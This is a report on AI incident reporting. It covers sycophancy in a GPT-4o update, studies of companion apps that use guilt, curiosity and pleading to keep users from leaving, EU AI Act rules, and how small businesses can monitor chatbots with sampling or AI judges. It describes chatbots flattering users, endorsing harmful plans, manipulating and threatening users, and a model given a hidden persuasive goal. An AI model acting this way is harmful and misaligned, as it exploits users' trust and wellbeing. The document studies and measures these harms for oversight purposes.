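One user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, called the new behaviour "manipulation". Whether the word fits depends on how the flattery worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh, from manipulation, which gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

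Flattery doesn't have to push anyone towards anything. The technical term for it in AI is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Suppose the cleaning shop's bot is talking to a hesitant buyer. Telling her what the descaler removes and how long it takes is rational persuasion. Complimenting her taste in bathroom tiles is flattery. Warning her that only two bottles are left when there are 200 in the warehouse is manipulation.

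Much of GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025 was flattery, but OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In those cases, it influenced users through false approval instead of reasons. Akbulut and colleagues would count this as manipulation only if it were deliberate, and OpenAI did not intend it. For incident reporting, effect is a more practical test than intent, because outsiders can see a chatbot's answers but have no direct way to know its developer's motives.

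### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Makers of companion apps have a clearer motive to manipulate users, because many earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user and say goodbye to each app 200 times. The model chatted for four exchanges, then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies.

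| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the bot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the bot grabbing the user's arm. The study's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%.

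Since the users were simulated, these figures show how the apps respond to a goodbye but don't measure how often real people receive such a reply. De Freitas and colleagues also searched three sets of real conversations, from Flourish, the older chatbot Cleverbot and an earlier experiment with a companion bot. They found a goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations, depending on the set. If people say goodbye about as often on the five manipulative apps, about 43 to 87 of every 1,000 conversations would include a manipulative reply. This estimate is rough because people say goodbye more often after long conversations.

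The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective tactic, in which the bot begged them to stay because it needed them, kept them for 42 seconds.

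People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some stayed to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written again after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the hint about one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

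### Measurements from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the full test of the six apps, but newer studies have found similar behaviour. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined Replika and four other companion apps in November 2025. When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the bots expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision. Nomi's bot answered, "Wait, please don't go!" The researchers sent only one such message to each app, so this shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

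They also counted 276 "dark patterns" across the five apps, designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Many had nothing to do with conversation, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Others used the simulated relationship. For example, Replika shows its character behind the subscription screen, and three of the apps have levels for the relationship.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and most also shared parts of their chats. Some companions had begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate, and the researchers recruited people partly because they had posted about their relationships. But the study covers real relationships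 over time, which the experiments do not.

General assistants can also respond differently to a vulnerable user. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) presented six commercial models with the same hasty decisions in different emotional tones. When the user sounded distressed instead of neutral, the average endorsement score, assigned by an independent AI judge, rose from 27.9 to 41.8. The effect was large for two Google models and absent for Claude Opus. This resembles the April update more than the goodbye messages do, because the model encourages people when they most need a second opinion.

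Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger experiment with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% did when they gave it only the goal. Yet the version told to use the cues often changed no more minds than the other. Appeals to guilt and fear were even associated with less change, perhaps because people recognized them as manipulative. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to estimate how much harm a chatbot does.

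### Why manipulation doesn't fit an incident threshold

Suppose a man says goodnight to a companion app every evening, and its reply keeps him there 82 seconds longer than a neutral one would, the largest average difference in the experiment. If the effect didn't wear off, he would lose about eight hours a year. No single evening would be worth reporting, and no log entry would show when the habit became dependence. Chen and Hiniker cite research on social media in which users experienced this kind of pressure as a normal part of maintaining a relationship. They conclude that remedies must address the platform's design, not separate moments of deception.

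The person affected may also be content. People liked the April version of GPT-4o when they tried it, and someone who quits her job after ChatGPT has praised her business plan may be grateful for the encouragement. Long use does not prove harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks later, the word games had turned out to be more habit-forming than the companion.

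The AI Act's definition of a serious incident starts from an "incident or malfunction", which implies that something has gone wrong. That fits the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI did not want the result, but a goodbye message that keeps people in the app may work exactly as the company hoped. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had written such behaviour into their apps or it had emerged from training. The OECD's definition avoids this problem because it also covers harm from a system's development and normal use. But a company that manipulates users on purpose would have to report its own business model, and it is unlikely to do so if the definition is vague.

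### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans manipulation whatever the system's risk class. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission's guidelines interpret it. All of these conditions must hold:

- A company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or uses it.
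- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, cumulative effects, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

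Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission does not require the company to have intended harm. It makes an exception if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. OpenAI could have claimed this exception for the GPT-4o update, since it acted within days. A critic could reply that OpenAI knew about the risk and launched the update without testing for it.

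The goodbye messages probably meet the condition about techniques, because they exploit curiosity and politeness. An extra 82 seconds is much less likely to meet the condition about harm. A company that used the same tactics on a lonely teenager every night for a year might meet it, but somebody would have to prove the effect on her health. Rauh and colleagues leave open whether the dark patterns they found break the ban.

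Article 5, the Act's strictest rule, requires a company that discovers a breach to stop, but not to report it. Breaking the ban does not make an ordinary chatbot high-risk, so the reporting duty in Article 73 does not apply. That duty could apply if the system was already high-risk for another reason, since the Commission's guidelines accept that some uses of high-risk systems are also prohibited, according to Inside Privacy.

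The ban was also new in April 2025. It had applied only since 2 February, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The law firm CMS points out that there were no penalties before 2 August and no authorities to monitor compliance.

Rauh and colleagues want the EU to class AI services that can easily form relationships with users as high-risk. That would bring companion apps under Article 73, but the article covers only serious harm, so it would still exclude almost everything that De Freitas and colleagues measured.

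### A change in behaviour as a trigger

Since the harm is hard to observe, a reporting rule could be based on the chatbot's behaviour instead. A company would run the same test conversations before and after each update and report a sharp change for the worse. In a hypothetical example, a company uses 500 conversations in which someone describes a reckless plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine. The old version endorses the plan in 25 of them (5%) and the new version in 100 (20%). The company would report this increase without waiting for evidence that anyone had been injured.

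A test like this could have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update before launch. OpenAI could then have fixed the model and would have had nothing to report. The trigger matters when the changed version has already reached the public. It would need a minimum number of failures as well as a ratio, because a rise from one bad answer in 500 to two doubles the rate but could easily be due to chance.

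The rule would also have to specify the direction of the change, because users can become very upset when a company makes a companion safer. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how people react when model changes or new safety rules interrupt their relationship with an AI companion. De Freitas and colleagues report that users described something like grief when Replika removed erotic role play. A rule that counted any large change would require a report when a company fixed a problem as well as when it introduced one. That may be justified, since users might benefit from a warning in either case, but a regulator looking for manipulation would need to tell the two apart.

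The larger gap is that some apps have behaved this way from the start. If PolyBuzz answers 59% of goodbyes with pressure to stay both this year and next, there is no change to report. Such apps need to be judged against a fixed limit or against other apps. Flourish, another companion app, has a rate of zero, so 59% is difficult to defend as unavoidable.

Companies could also choose easy test conversations or train their models to pass them. An authority could reduce this problem by setting some of the conversations itself and keeping them secret. The tests are also cheap enough for outsiders to run, as De Freitas and colleagues showed by analyzing 1,200 goodbyes.

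### A pattern of complaints as a trigger

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday complaints had alerted it to a problem. But the flattery was so exaggerated that people shared it as a joke as well as a warning, and ChatGPT had an enormous number of users who could notice it. A milder version might have stayed in place for months.

The last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that complaints mainly reveal clumsy manipulation. They showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and asked whether they would stop using it or warn others about it. On a 100-point scale, the intention to spread negative comments was 67 when the bot grabbed the user's arm and 35 when it replied neutrally. It was 36 when the bot said it had one more thing to say, the tactic that had kept people longest in the earlier experiment. Participants recognised this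 tactic as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but apparently didn't think it was worth complaining about.

Complaints can still help compare products. Rauh and colleagues searched 13,984 app store reviews for the problems they had recorded and found similar differences between the apps. But they looked only at the 20 closest matches for each problem, so their results don't show how many users complained about it.

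Software might make manipulation easier to notice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a prototype that highlights manipulative language in a chatbot's replies, names the tactic and counts the flagged replies. At the end, the user gets a one-page summary, which would support a complaint much better than a vague feeling that the chatbot is clingy. The count would still have the weakness that Akbulut and colleagues found, because a reply full of guilt-tripping may influence people less than a single well-placed hint.

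The two triggers work better together. Complaints show which behaviour to test, and the test shows whether it is widespread and when it began. If several people say that a companion chatbot pressures them to stay when they try to end a conversation, the company can send it 200 goodbyes that same day, without having to establish whether any of the users became ill.

### Which tests the cases meet

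Neither case fits the existing rules well, mainly because nobody has connected a particular injury with the update or with a goodbye message.

| Test | GPT-4o update | Goodbye messages |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI hazard | Yes, because praise for a harmful plan could plausibly lead to injury | Yes, if dependence is a plausible result |
| OECD, AI incident | Only if it actually harmed someone, which includes psychological harm | Only if they actually harmed someone |
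| AI Incident Database | Yes, for a specific user who relied on an answer and was harmed; otherwise probably an issue | Probably an issue, unless a specific user was harmed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 ban | Doubtful, because significant harm is unproven and OpenAI could call the effect incidental | Doubtful, because significant harm is unproven |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because ChatGPT is not a high-risk system | No, because companion apps are not high-risk systems |
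| Measured change after an update | Yes, if OpenAI had tested for flattery | No, if the app has always behaved this way |
| Pattern of complaints | Yes | Only for the cruder tactics |

If OpenAI released the same update today, it might have to report the update under Article 55 as the model's developer, but only if the flattery led to serious harm, for example to someone's mental health. An update that made millions of answers worse without a known injury would not have to be reported.

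## Whether a small business can detect its chatbot's failures

Every reporting rule depends on somebody noticing that a chatbot has failed. Suppose the shop that sells cleaning products now has 2,000 chatbot conversations a month and six employees, none of whom works with AI. In an average month, the bot gives one customer dangerous advice about mixing products. It also promises ten customers refunds the shop doesn't offer, and wrongly tells 40 others they can't return an unopened item. These numbers are invented, so any calculations about the shop are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured how often small businesses' chatbots fail.

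In a few hours a month, the owner can find examples of the false promises and false refusals. She is unlikely to find the dangerous answer unless she searches for it or pays for software that does.

### What customers report

User complaints exposed Tessa's dieting advice, Cursor's invented login rule and GPT-4o's flattery. These cases make complaints look more reliable than they are, because a failure that nobody complained about would not have become well known.

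Complaints alert the shop's owner most often to false promises. If half of the ten customers ask for the promised refund, the owner hears about the mistake five times a month. Complaints about false refusals are much rarer. If 2% of the 40 customers check the policy and complain, as in the furniture shop example, the owner gets about one complaint every five weeks, and an employee probably settles it without asking where the customer got the idea.

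A dangerous answer may not produce a complaint. A customer who coughs for an hour after mixing bleach and descaler on a chatbot's advice may blame herself. If she calls a poison centre, the staff learn about the gas but perhaps not about the chatbot.

Other industries collect reports from several groups for this reason. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes an emergency room study in which health care staff found the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found some too. In American aviation, air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports about aircraft hitting wildlife and added information to another 7%. For pesticides, the reporting network includes farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres.

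The employee who handles returns at a small shop probably learns about the chatbot's false promises weeks before the owner does. Whenever a customer mentions a rule that doesn't exist, that employee could ask "Did the chatbot tell you that?" and write down the answer.

### Whether there is a transcript to read

A business owner needs the transcript to investigate a complaint, and whether she has it depends on the vendor's settings and terms. PureThemes' *Chat History* explains that the company's website chatbot, PurioChat, stores no conversations unless the site's owner turns on chat history. PureThemes chose this default to protect visitors' privacy, but an owner who leaves the setting off will have no transcripts to search.

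Milly Software, which sells a chatbot for online shops, deletes transcripts after 90 days on its cheaper plans but not on the more expensive ones. It keeps the daily totals, so a shop would still know how many people had used the chatbot but not what it had told them. *Extended Conversation History Retention Policy* (Su, 2026) lists longer limits for the chatbot service Chat Data, from half a year on the free plan to five years on the professional plan.

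Access can also change after a business installs a chatbot. In *Hiding Conversations Behind the Pro Plan*, a post on a WordPress forum, a site owner complains that after an update, a chatbot plugin let only paying users view the AI's conversations with customers. These four examples show how much the terms vary, but they are too few to show what is typical.

A shop that keeps chatbot transcripts for only ninety days may delete them before a dispute arises. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot of its chatbot's answer about three months after the conversation. Without the transcripts, the shop's owner can't easily check whether a customer's screenshot is genuine, and she can't find out who else received the same answer.

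### Reading a sample

If the transcripts exist, the owner could read 100 of the month's 2,000 conversations at random. At one minute each, this takes an hour and 40 minutes. Her chance of finding a failure depends on how common it is:

| Failure | Conversations affected in the month | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 1 | 5% |
| False promise of a refund | 10 | 40% |
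| False refusal of a return | 40 | 87% |

Reading a sample is therefore a good way to find the false refusals, which customers rarely report, but it would turn up the dangerous answer only about once in 20 months.

Reading more doesn't help much unless the owner reads nearly everything. If exactly one of the month's 2,000 conversations is dangerous, she has to read 1,900 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. But one in 2,000 is an average, and about 37% of months would have no dangerous answer. The chance that *n* conversations are all harmless is (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 6,000. The owner would therefore have to read every conversation for three months, about 100 hours of reading, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

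A sample with no failures is also weak evidence that the bot is safe. If the owner reads 100 conversations and finds nothing wrong, the month could still contain almost 60 bad ones. A common statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* clean cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% here.

The owner can do much better by searching for particular words, although this finds only the dangers she has already thought of. If 40 conversations a month mention bleach, ammonia or mixing, she can read them all in 40 minutes, and the dangerous answer is probably among them. She should search the bot's replies as well as the customers' questions, because a customer may only ask, "Can I use both?"

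The owner can also test the bot by asking it questions herself, which doesn't involve any customer's data. If the bot gets a question about returns wrong one time in five, asking it ten times gives her an 89% chance of seeing the error at least once. She should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, though she may not know about a change unless the vendor tells her.

All of these methods require someone who can recognise a bad answer. The owner knows her returns policy and has read the label on the descaler, but a pharmacy's bookkeeper might see nothing wrong with advice to take a double dose after a missed tablet.

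### A second model as judge

Software can check every conversation. A classifier sorts conversations into categories such as harmful and harmless. In a newer approach, a second language model acts as a judge. It receives the transcript and a written question, such as whether the bot promised a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and returns a verdict, often with a reason.

Suppose such a tool catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In an average month at the shop, it would produce these results for dangerous advice:

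| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.9 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 1,979 |

The flags include a little over 20 false alarms for each true one, so only about 4% are correct. But the owner can read 21 flagged conversations in about 20 minutes, and if the month contains a dangerous answer, there is a 90% chance that it is among them. Reading randomly chosen conversations for the same 20 minutes would give her about a 1% chance of finding it.

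The number of false alarms matters more to the shop than their share. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large volumes of alerts burden the people who check them. A company with 2 million conversations a month would get 20,000 false alarms from the same tool. The shop would have a similar problem if the tool wrongly flagged 5% of its harmless conversations, or about 100 a month. An owner who had found nothing in the first 80 might well stop reading.

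Many small businesses can afford this kind of checking. Fin, a customer service chatbot vendor, sells automated review of every conversation as an add-on. It costs $99 a month for the first 1,000 conversations and 12 cents for each additional one up to 5,000, so the shop would pay $219 a month for 2,000 conversations. Without the add-on, a business sees overall performance measures, such as the share of conversations the bot resolved. These may hide the problem, because a conversation could count as resolved when the customer believed a false refusal and left.

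The ready-made checks don't cover everything the shop needs. Tyrangiel's *Monitors explained* describes templates for Fin's chatbot that flag possible health risks, legal and security issues, and financially vulnerable customers. Finding false promises and refusals automatically requires scoring conversations against the business's own support content and policies, which was still a planned feature as of June 2026. The owner could partly make up for this by writing her own criteria, such as that the bot must never refuse the return of an unopened item, but she would have to update them whenever the policy changed.

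Fin publishes its prices but no error rate for these checks, so a buyer can't tell whether 90% and 1% are realistic. Even the specialist classifier in the mental health chatbot Ash missed 80 risky conversations, which suggests caution.

If the vendor allows it, an owner could test a judge by giving it 20 conversations she has written, each containing a serious mistake. If it caught 18, its true detection rate could be from about 68% to 99%. That range is wide, but the test would expose a judge that misses half the mistakes. Learning this from real cases would take far longer, because the shop's chatbot gives only about one dangerous answer a month.

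Tyrangiel also describes a setting that automatically passes a conversation if it meets all the criteria scored by an AI judge. This saves a small business a lot of time, but nobody sees the failures the judge missed. Reading a few passed conversations each month would reveal the judge's common mistakes, though not rare ones.

### What monitors missed at Microsoft

Large companies also depend on people to notice failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others, and automated monitors detected the rest.

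Of the incidents that the monitors for generative AI reported, 11.0% turned out to be false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported. Chen and colleagues point out that almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service.

The 38.3% figure is not a good estimate for a shop, because most of the incidents were not wrong answers. Of the high-severity incidents examined closely, 49.8% involved slow or unavailable services, 35.7% failed deployments, and only 14.5% invalid output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. Customers notice an outage immediately but may never notice a false refusal. The percentage also covers only detected incidents, so it can't show how many failures went unnoticed.

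Microsoft's monitors also need more traffic than a shop has. One of them raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. The shop has about three conversations an hour, so a single failure would exceed that threshold.

Still, the study found that users often reported the invalid output, even though Microsoft had engineers and automated monitoring. A shop has neither, so almost every wrong answer it discovers will be one that a customer or an employee reports, unless it buys a tool that checks the content of conversations.

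### Alerts from vendors and outsiders

Vendors have far more conversations to examine. Suppose the shop's vendor has 200 similar clients, who together have 400,000 conversations a month. The vendor would collect 6,000 conversations in less than half a day, while the shop would need three months. If the vendor's staff spent 100 hours reading them, that would be half an hour per client.

A vendor's monitoring tools may not detect the failures that a business would need to report. Fin's add-on includes a tool that alerts the business when the number of conversations on a topic suddenly increases. This would help if a delivery company went on strike and hundreds of customers asked where their parcels were. It wouldn't alert the business if the chatbot gave one customer dangerous advice about bleach, because a single conversation doesn't cause a sudden increase.

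If the fault is in the underlying model, the vendor also needs a way to tell the model's developer. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and cloud companies and found that only six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. The companies may have channels that these documents leave out.

Researchers and journalists are unlikely to find failures in a particular shop's chatbot. They test popular companion apps, but have little reason to send hundreds of questions to the chatbot of one cleaning products shop. There are exceptions, such as the German consumer association that sued a cosmetic clinic over its chatbot's claims. Research on the underlying models is more useful to small businesses. If researchers find that a new version of a model gives worse advice about medicines, a pharmacy can ask its vendor which version its chatbot uses.

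### What small firms do at present

There is little evidence about how small businesses monitor customer-facing chatbots. For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least five employees in early 2025. Among those using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, and the figure for the smallest firms was 87%.

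In interviews that followed a survey of businesses, only a few had a specific procedure for checking AI output, and it was usually up to the person using the AI. One business had the employee who generated a blog post proofread it. That works for a draft, but customers see a chatbot's answer before any employee can check it. The survey found that 71% of businesses using AI for language tasks had bought external or ready-made systems, so many of them depend on whatever monitoring the vendor provides.

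Small firms also rarely have anyone to do the technical work. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that only 3% of micro businesses had someone in an IT role looking after cyber security, 21% had a formal plan for responding to incidents, and 12% reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. Among businesses of all sizes that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for managing its risks. The survey asked about cyber security rather than chatbot errors, but a firm that doesn't review its suppliers for security risks probably doesn't review its chatbot vendor for bad advice either.

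Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* reports a much lower figure, with only 9% of small companies monitoring their AI systems in production. That number is doubtful, because the survey's conclusion gives it as 29%. The 351 participants came largely from newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, and "small" meant up to 500 employees. The results also include companies that were still evaluating generative AI, some of which may have had nothing to monitor yet.

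Businesses that do check conversations seem to check only some of them. The trade publication CX Foundation (2026) reports that Fin's customers had been using a mix of manual tools that covered a small portion of their conversations. Fin had an interest in describing those tools as inadequate because it was launching a product to replace them. But an owner who reads 100 out of 2,000 conversations is also checking only a small portion.

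### Which failures are easiest to detect

The four kinds of failure differ in who notices them and in whether there is something to check the answer against. This ranking runs from easiest to hardest for a small shop:

| Failure | Who is likely to notice | What to compare the answer with | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised promise | The customer, when she asks for the money | The shop's policy | False refusals |
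| 2. Data leak | The customer who sees someone else's details | The account that placed the order | Thefts from the vendor's systems |
| 3. Harmful advice | An expert, or someone who becomes ill | Labels and safety guidance | Illnesses that nobody connects with the chatbot |
| 4. Manipulation | Often nobody | Stock levels and prices, if the bot invents a shortage or discount | Flattery and pressure without a false statement |

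False promises are the easiest failures to detect because customers have a financial reason to mention them, and the owner can check them against her own policy. She can find false refusals by reading a sample of conversations if they are as common as in this example. Without sampling, they would be harder to detect than leaks, since the customer usually leaves without complaining.

Anyone can recognise a stranger's name and address, so identifying a leak takes no expertise. But the customer who sees the details isn't the person they belong to, and she may close the window without reporting the leak. If customers log in, the vendor can automatically check whether the order on the screen belongs to the person in the conversation, without judging the meaning of the answer.

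Harmful advice is harder to detect because it can look reasonable and the harm happens outside the conversation. Missing a single case also matters most for this kind of failure. A shop with an obvious danger, such as products that release gas when mixed, should therefore search its chatbot's conversations for that danger every month, even if it does no other monitoring.

Manipulation is the hardest failure to detect because the customer may be pleased with her purchase, and none of the bot's messages has to be false. It can also increase sales, so the figures the owner watches most closely would make the bot look successful. Manipulation that relies on an invented fact is easier to detect. If the bot claims that only two bottles are left, software can check this against the stock list.

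### The privacy cost of looking

Most of these methods involve reading what customers typed, which can be more awkward in a small business than in a large one. The owner of a village pharmacy may know the customer who asked the bot about a pregnancy test.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations collect only the data they need to detect and document incidents, and remove or replace identifying details where possible. They also cite research showing that people can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. Details that make a transcript sensitive may also be necessary to understand it. For example, if a chatbot told a customer to double the dose of a blood pressure medicine, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the advice was dangerous if the transcript no longer mentioned the medicine.

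Stored transcripts can also be stolen. A shop that has 2,000 conversations a month and keeps the transcripts for five years holds 120,000 of them. PureThemes stores nothing by default, which avoids this risk but leaves almost no way to detect failures except complaints and test questions. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary transcripts after a few months and keep only those connected with a complaint or a suspected failure.

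With the automated checking tool in the example, the owner opens about 21 conversations a month instead of 2,000. But another company's model may process all 2,000, so customers should know about the checking. If the owner pastes transcripts into a general assistant to save $219, she may be sending health information to a company that has no contract with the shop to protect it.

### Why a business might prefer not to know

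The deadlines in many reporting rules, including Article 73 of the AI Act and the GDPR, start only when a business becomes aware of a failure, because nobody can report what they don't know. But this lets a business postpone the work and legal risk of reporting by not looking for failures. If the law required a report for each dangerous answer, a shop with the tool in the example would file about 11 a year. An identical shop that had switched off its chat history might file none, so the careless shop would look safer.

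Other rules partly counteract this. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt even though nothing suggests that it knew about the chatbot's error when he bought the tickets. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, so a business can't ignore its systems. But a customer can claim compensation only after discovering the error, and businesses face no similar expectation to detect wrong answers from a low-risk chatbot.

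Automated tools also make it harder to say when the owner becomes aware of a failure. If awareness begins when the software flags a conversation, she has about 21 deadlines a month, 20 of them for false alarms. If it begins when she reads the conversation and recognises the danger, she can delay the deadline by not opening the list. Counting the deadline from when a person confirms the failure would work better if the law also limited how long a flag could go unread, perhaps to a few days for possible injuries.

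A law could also cover failures that a business should have known about. For a shop with six employees, the standard would have to be modest, such as keeping transcripts for a few months, recording complaints about the bot and searching for obvious dangers. Without such a list, the owner couldn't tell whether she had done enough, and a court might later judge her by what a company with a monitoring team would have found.

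### Vendor or shop

The case for making vendors responsible for detection is mainly practical, because they have the logs, the technical staff and enough conversations to find rare failures. One vendor can build a check for dangerous advice and run it for 200 shops, most of which would never build or buy one. Many small firms don't review their suppliers, so a legal duty on the vendor would also protect those firms' customers.

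But a vendor has reasons not to look hard for failures. Every failure it reports is a fault in its own product. It may also charge for the checks, as Fin does, or for the conversations its bot completes. Fin bills partly by the number of successful resolutions, so it gains nothing from discovering that some of them were wrong. Including the checks in the basic price would solve one of these problems, but a shop that sells birthday cards would then help pay for checks that mainly matter to shops selling hazardous products such as drain cleaner.

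The shop also has information that the vendor lacks. If the owner uploaded last year's returns policy, the bot's answers will match the document, and a judge that compares the two will find nothing wrong. The vendor doesn't know that the shop changed its descaler supplier in March or that three customers rang about the same refund. And because the vendor handles the conversations on the shop's behalf, its contract would have to allow it to examine them for failures.

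Sidhu and colleagues list the division of responsibility for monitoring as an open problem. For a small shop, the most workable division follows what each side can see:

- **The vendor** switches transcripts on by default, keeps them for a fixed minimum period and lets every client search them without paying extra. It checks all conversations for leaks and dangerous advice, warns each affected client and announces changes to the model.
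- **The shop** keeps its documents up to date, records complaints, asks the bot test questions about its own policies and reads what the vendor flags.

The vendor's part would cost much less than 200 shops would spend doing the same work separately. The shop's part would take an hour or two a month, and it would put the flagged conversation in front of someone who can act on it. The vendor can see that the bot told a customer that descaler is safe to use with bleach, but the owner can look up her order, see that she bought both last week, and phone her.

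## Proposals for reporting below the level of serious harm

No AI incident reporting law requires the owner of the cleaning products shop to tell an authority about her chatbot's dangerous answers, false promises or false refusals. Several researchers and American legislators have proposed systems that would collect reports of such events. The proposals differ on which reports should be compulsory, and some of their forms include fields for details that a shop with six employees doesn't have.

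### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has published one of the most detailed schemes. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose three channels, all leading to an independent body outside the company:

- Companies must report the incidents that regulations specify.
- Organisations and professionals may report incidents that the regulations don't cover.
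- Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs can report harm they have experienced or discovered.

Dixon and Frase propose that one national authority set minimum reporting requirements and that other agencies adapt them to their own fields. They propose this because American health care has no such authority. Voluntary reporting there missed incidents, and the states applied a shared list of reportable events so differently that nobody could combine their figures.

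Their best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from road safety. Between 2016 and 2021, the American agency NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 crashes from July 2021 to May 2023. The order can't explain the whole increase, since more cars had these systems by then and an investigation takes far more work than a log entry. But the agency learned of many crashes through it that it would otherwise have missed.

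A year later, Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, described what a mandatory report should contain and proposed covering near misses as well as actual harm. They define a near miss as an event in which chance or some intervention prevented harm. Unlike the OECD, they separate near misses from hazards, which they leave to voluntary reports. Under their proposal, a report would be mandatory if a customer got a wrong answer about bleach but read the label in time. A false statement in the shop's product list that could lead to such answers would be a hazard, so reporting it would be voluntary.

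This definition is broad. It sets no minimum loss, so a wrongly refused refund of €30 counts. It could also include every dangerous answer that a safety filter blocks, which the AI Incident Database usually leaves out. A vendor with a good filter might then have to file thousands of reports, while a vendor without one would report only the failures it noticed. Dixon and Frase leave a severity scale to later research, and they wrote in an earlier paper that regulators would have to define the covered incidents by type of harm, scale and company to keep the duty proportionate.

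The full form has nine components. One of them, severity, has seven parts, including how long the harm lasted and whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out. Companies would also attach technical documents about the system, the model and the training data, which a shop does not have. Citizens would get a shorter form that asks about the event, the system and the circumstances. The shorter form would suit most shops better, but a shop would count as a business and have to complete the full form.

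### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines nine American industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. From the literature on these industries and on AI, Wei and Heim derived seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ, then used them to classify individual systems and look for common practices. The last column applies their dimensions to the bleach answer.

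| Dimension | Options | The shop's bleach answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Warning other shops, or penalising the vendor |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Customer to shop, shop to vendor, vendor to authority |
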